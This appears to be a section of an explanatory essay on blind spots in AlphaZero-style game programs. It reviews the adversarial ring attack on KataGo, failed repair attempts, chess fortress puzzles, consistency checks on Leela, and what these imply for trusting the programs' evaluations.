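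David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. Suppose an algorithm counts a group's three liberties by moving from stone to stone. If the stones form a line, it reaches the end and counts three. If they form a ring, it never reaches an end, so it may count six or nine, and the group looks safe. The online discussion *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* compares this to a common programming mistake, forgetting to record which points the algorithm has already visited. The faulty rule is simpler than the correct one and works for every group without a loop. Large loops are rare in Go, so self-play provides little pressure to learn the correct rule.

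Wang and colleagues found some support for this. In several positions, they broke the ring by changing one or two stones, without affecting which groups were safe or which move was best. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the altered positions very differently from the originals. This shows that the ring causes the error, but not that the network is counting liberties twice.

### Why deeper search did not cure it

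More search helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake after 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

But a search can correct the network only by reaching positions where the danger is obvious. Until then, the network misjudges rings in the same way in each new position, so averaging does not remove the error. The attacker also learned to set its traps earlier. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture when it searched with 10 million simulations, compared with 6.4 moves when its search was weaker. In five positions from games KataGo played with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

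### Three attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 400 games against a retrained version of KataGo that used search, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the older type of network, which passes information between neighbouring points. These are the results of attackers trained against each repaired program:

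| Repair | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training, until May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers still used rings, with variations in size and shape that hardly matter to a person. Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly when the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of its games, but KataGo's search was limited to 512 simulations.

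The repairs did make attacks harder. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that the December 2023 version lost 65% of its games with 4,096 simulations but only 27% with 65,536. After the nine rounds of training, a new attacker that had not seen the earlier rounds won 81% of its games against KataGo with 512 simulations and 4% with 4,096. KataGo had learned to deal with the attacks it had met without learning a general rule about rings.

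The transformer also failed, so the older type of network cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent has the same blind spot will rarely learn to exploit it. They did not test a strong program trained in another way, so the cause could also be something more general about neural networks.

AlphaZero itself probably has similar weaknesses in Go. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues attacked a private copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations.

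### Fortresses and other unfamiliar chess positions

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 puzzles that chess players had composed or collected to fool computers. Some were fortresses, which the attacker can't break through, and others were modelled on a position by the physicist Roger Penrose. A version of AlphaZero with a reduced training setup solved only 4% of the puzzles, even with a million simulations per position.

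AlphaZero badly misjudged Penrose's original puzzle, in which White can draw by keeping the king on white squares and every other move loses. The network gave every legal move the same prior probability and predicted a win for White. Search then changed the prediction to a loss.

The researchers then let AlphaZero start self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It went on to solve 96% of them, so the network and the search could handle these positions and had mainly lacked experience with them. AlphaZero solved 88% of the remaining puzzles after practising on some of the set, but only 12% when it practised on one Penrose position and was tested on another kind. The test sets were small, but the gap suggests that it learned particular types of position and not the general idea of a fortress. Monroe and Chalmers's Leela transformer did recognise the fortress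 they tested, so this kind of training does not make a network miss every fortress.

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of AlphaZero players and rewarded most of them for reaching different positions from one another. The team solved more puzzles than a single AlphaZero. Even ordinary AlphaZero players, trained separately, solved more puzzles between them than one did alone, so some blind spots depend on chance in training.

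Leela's network can also miss wins in more ordinary positions. Sandmann and colleagues report that in the "forgotten puzzles", where a middle layer finds the winning move but the final output drops it, the network gives the player to move an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in puzzles it solves. Search corrects most of these errors, but not every error of this kind. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) shows a position from a game against Stockfish 12 in which Leela overlooked a forced checkmate in five moves, a typical search trap.

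### Changes that should make no difference

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for errors in Leela without needing to know the right evaluation. They compared pairs of positions that should have the same value. If a player has only one legal move, for example, making it should not change the expected result. Without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should not matter either. Leela ran 400 simulations per position, and the table shows how often its values differed by more than a given amount on the scale from −1 to +1:

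| Change | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The test with a single legal move gives the clearest evidence of error. The test with the recommended move is less conclusive, because AlphaZero-style values average over imperfect play, so playing the best move may change the value without any error. Swapping the colours probably causes so few problems because these programs already turn the board to face the player to move. The boards without pawns may have caused the most problems because they were random positions of a kind that self-play seldom reaches.

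A few of the errors were serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate.

With eight times as many simulations, large differences became three to almost seven times rarer. If that trend continued to the three million simulations per move that AlphaZero ran in matches, large differences would be between 100 and 3,000 times rarer than in the table. That is a long extrapolation, and the KataGo results show that some errors remain even with far more search.

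Go programs are sensitive to harmless changes too. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues added one or two stones where they could not affect the result. With two extra stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against raw networks and more than 58% of the time against programs running 50 simulations. In one example, the stones made KataGo choose a worse move. Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the input includes recent moves, which imply that KataGo had just wasted a turn. The ring attack is stronger evidence because it uses only legal moves in real games.

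### What self-play leaves out

In a small game, researchers can compare every evaluation with the position's true result. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe until it played perfectly against a perfect opponent. Their figures imply that its network still confused wins with losses in about 4% of all legal positions. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never seen in training. Sometimes the prior favoured the winning move while the value predicted a loss. To find such errors in Connect Four, they forced AlphaZero to play its lowest-rated moves, which led to more than 50,000 endgame positions that it misjudged badly.

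Joshi's experiments with search-contempt show how the same thing happens in chess. The network valued one position at 0.004, almost even, but a search valued it at −0.82, close to a certain loss. Ordinary search avoids such positions, so they do not appear in the training games and training does not correct the error. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) suggests a similar reason for a Go network's errors in a rare pattern where a player lets the opponent capture several stones to capture stones in return.

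An AlphaZero-style program may play imperfectly even in common positions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares a small program of this kind with a perfect Connect Four solver. Over 60 games, the program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, and its first error usually came within the first two moves. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of these "errors" may be moves that still win, only more slowly. In a sample game, however, the program repeatedly made moves that gave up a winning position.

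### Can AlphaZero's preferences still be trusted?

AlphaZero's preferences are most reliable where self-play has tested them many times against good replies. Its piece values and main openings were tested this way in millions of games, but its evaluation of a rare pawn structure or a locked position may never have been. If both sides in self-play overrate a certain kind of king position, neither will search for the refutation, and the mistake will not show up in the results.

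Studying the program's wins does not reveal where its evaluation goes wrong. Go players, including professionals, had been using KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before they did. A grandmaster who reads AlphaZero's wins against Stockfish 8 sees only plans that Stockfish failed to refute. Losses help a little, but they reveal only the errors that the opponent could punish. To test a preference such as king mobility, researchers would need to start games from positions where AlphaZero rates its king's situation more favorably than another strong engine does, or train an opponent to reach such positions and win from them.

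These errors seem to be rare. In Fluri's test of positions with only one legal move, 99.95% of those from real games stayed within 0.25. Ring-shaped groups seldom arise in ordinary Go, and people composed many of the chess puzzles to defeat computers. The attacks that beat strong programs in whole games were all in Go. The blind spots are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a preference that appears across hundreds of AlphaZero's chess games.

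How often an error occurs depends on the opponent, though. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious inconsistencies when they searched for positions that Leela misjudged as when they sampled positions at random. KataGo's weakness hardly mattered for years, until an opponent learned to produce the rings in almost every game.
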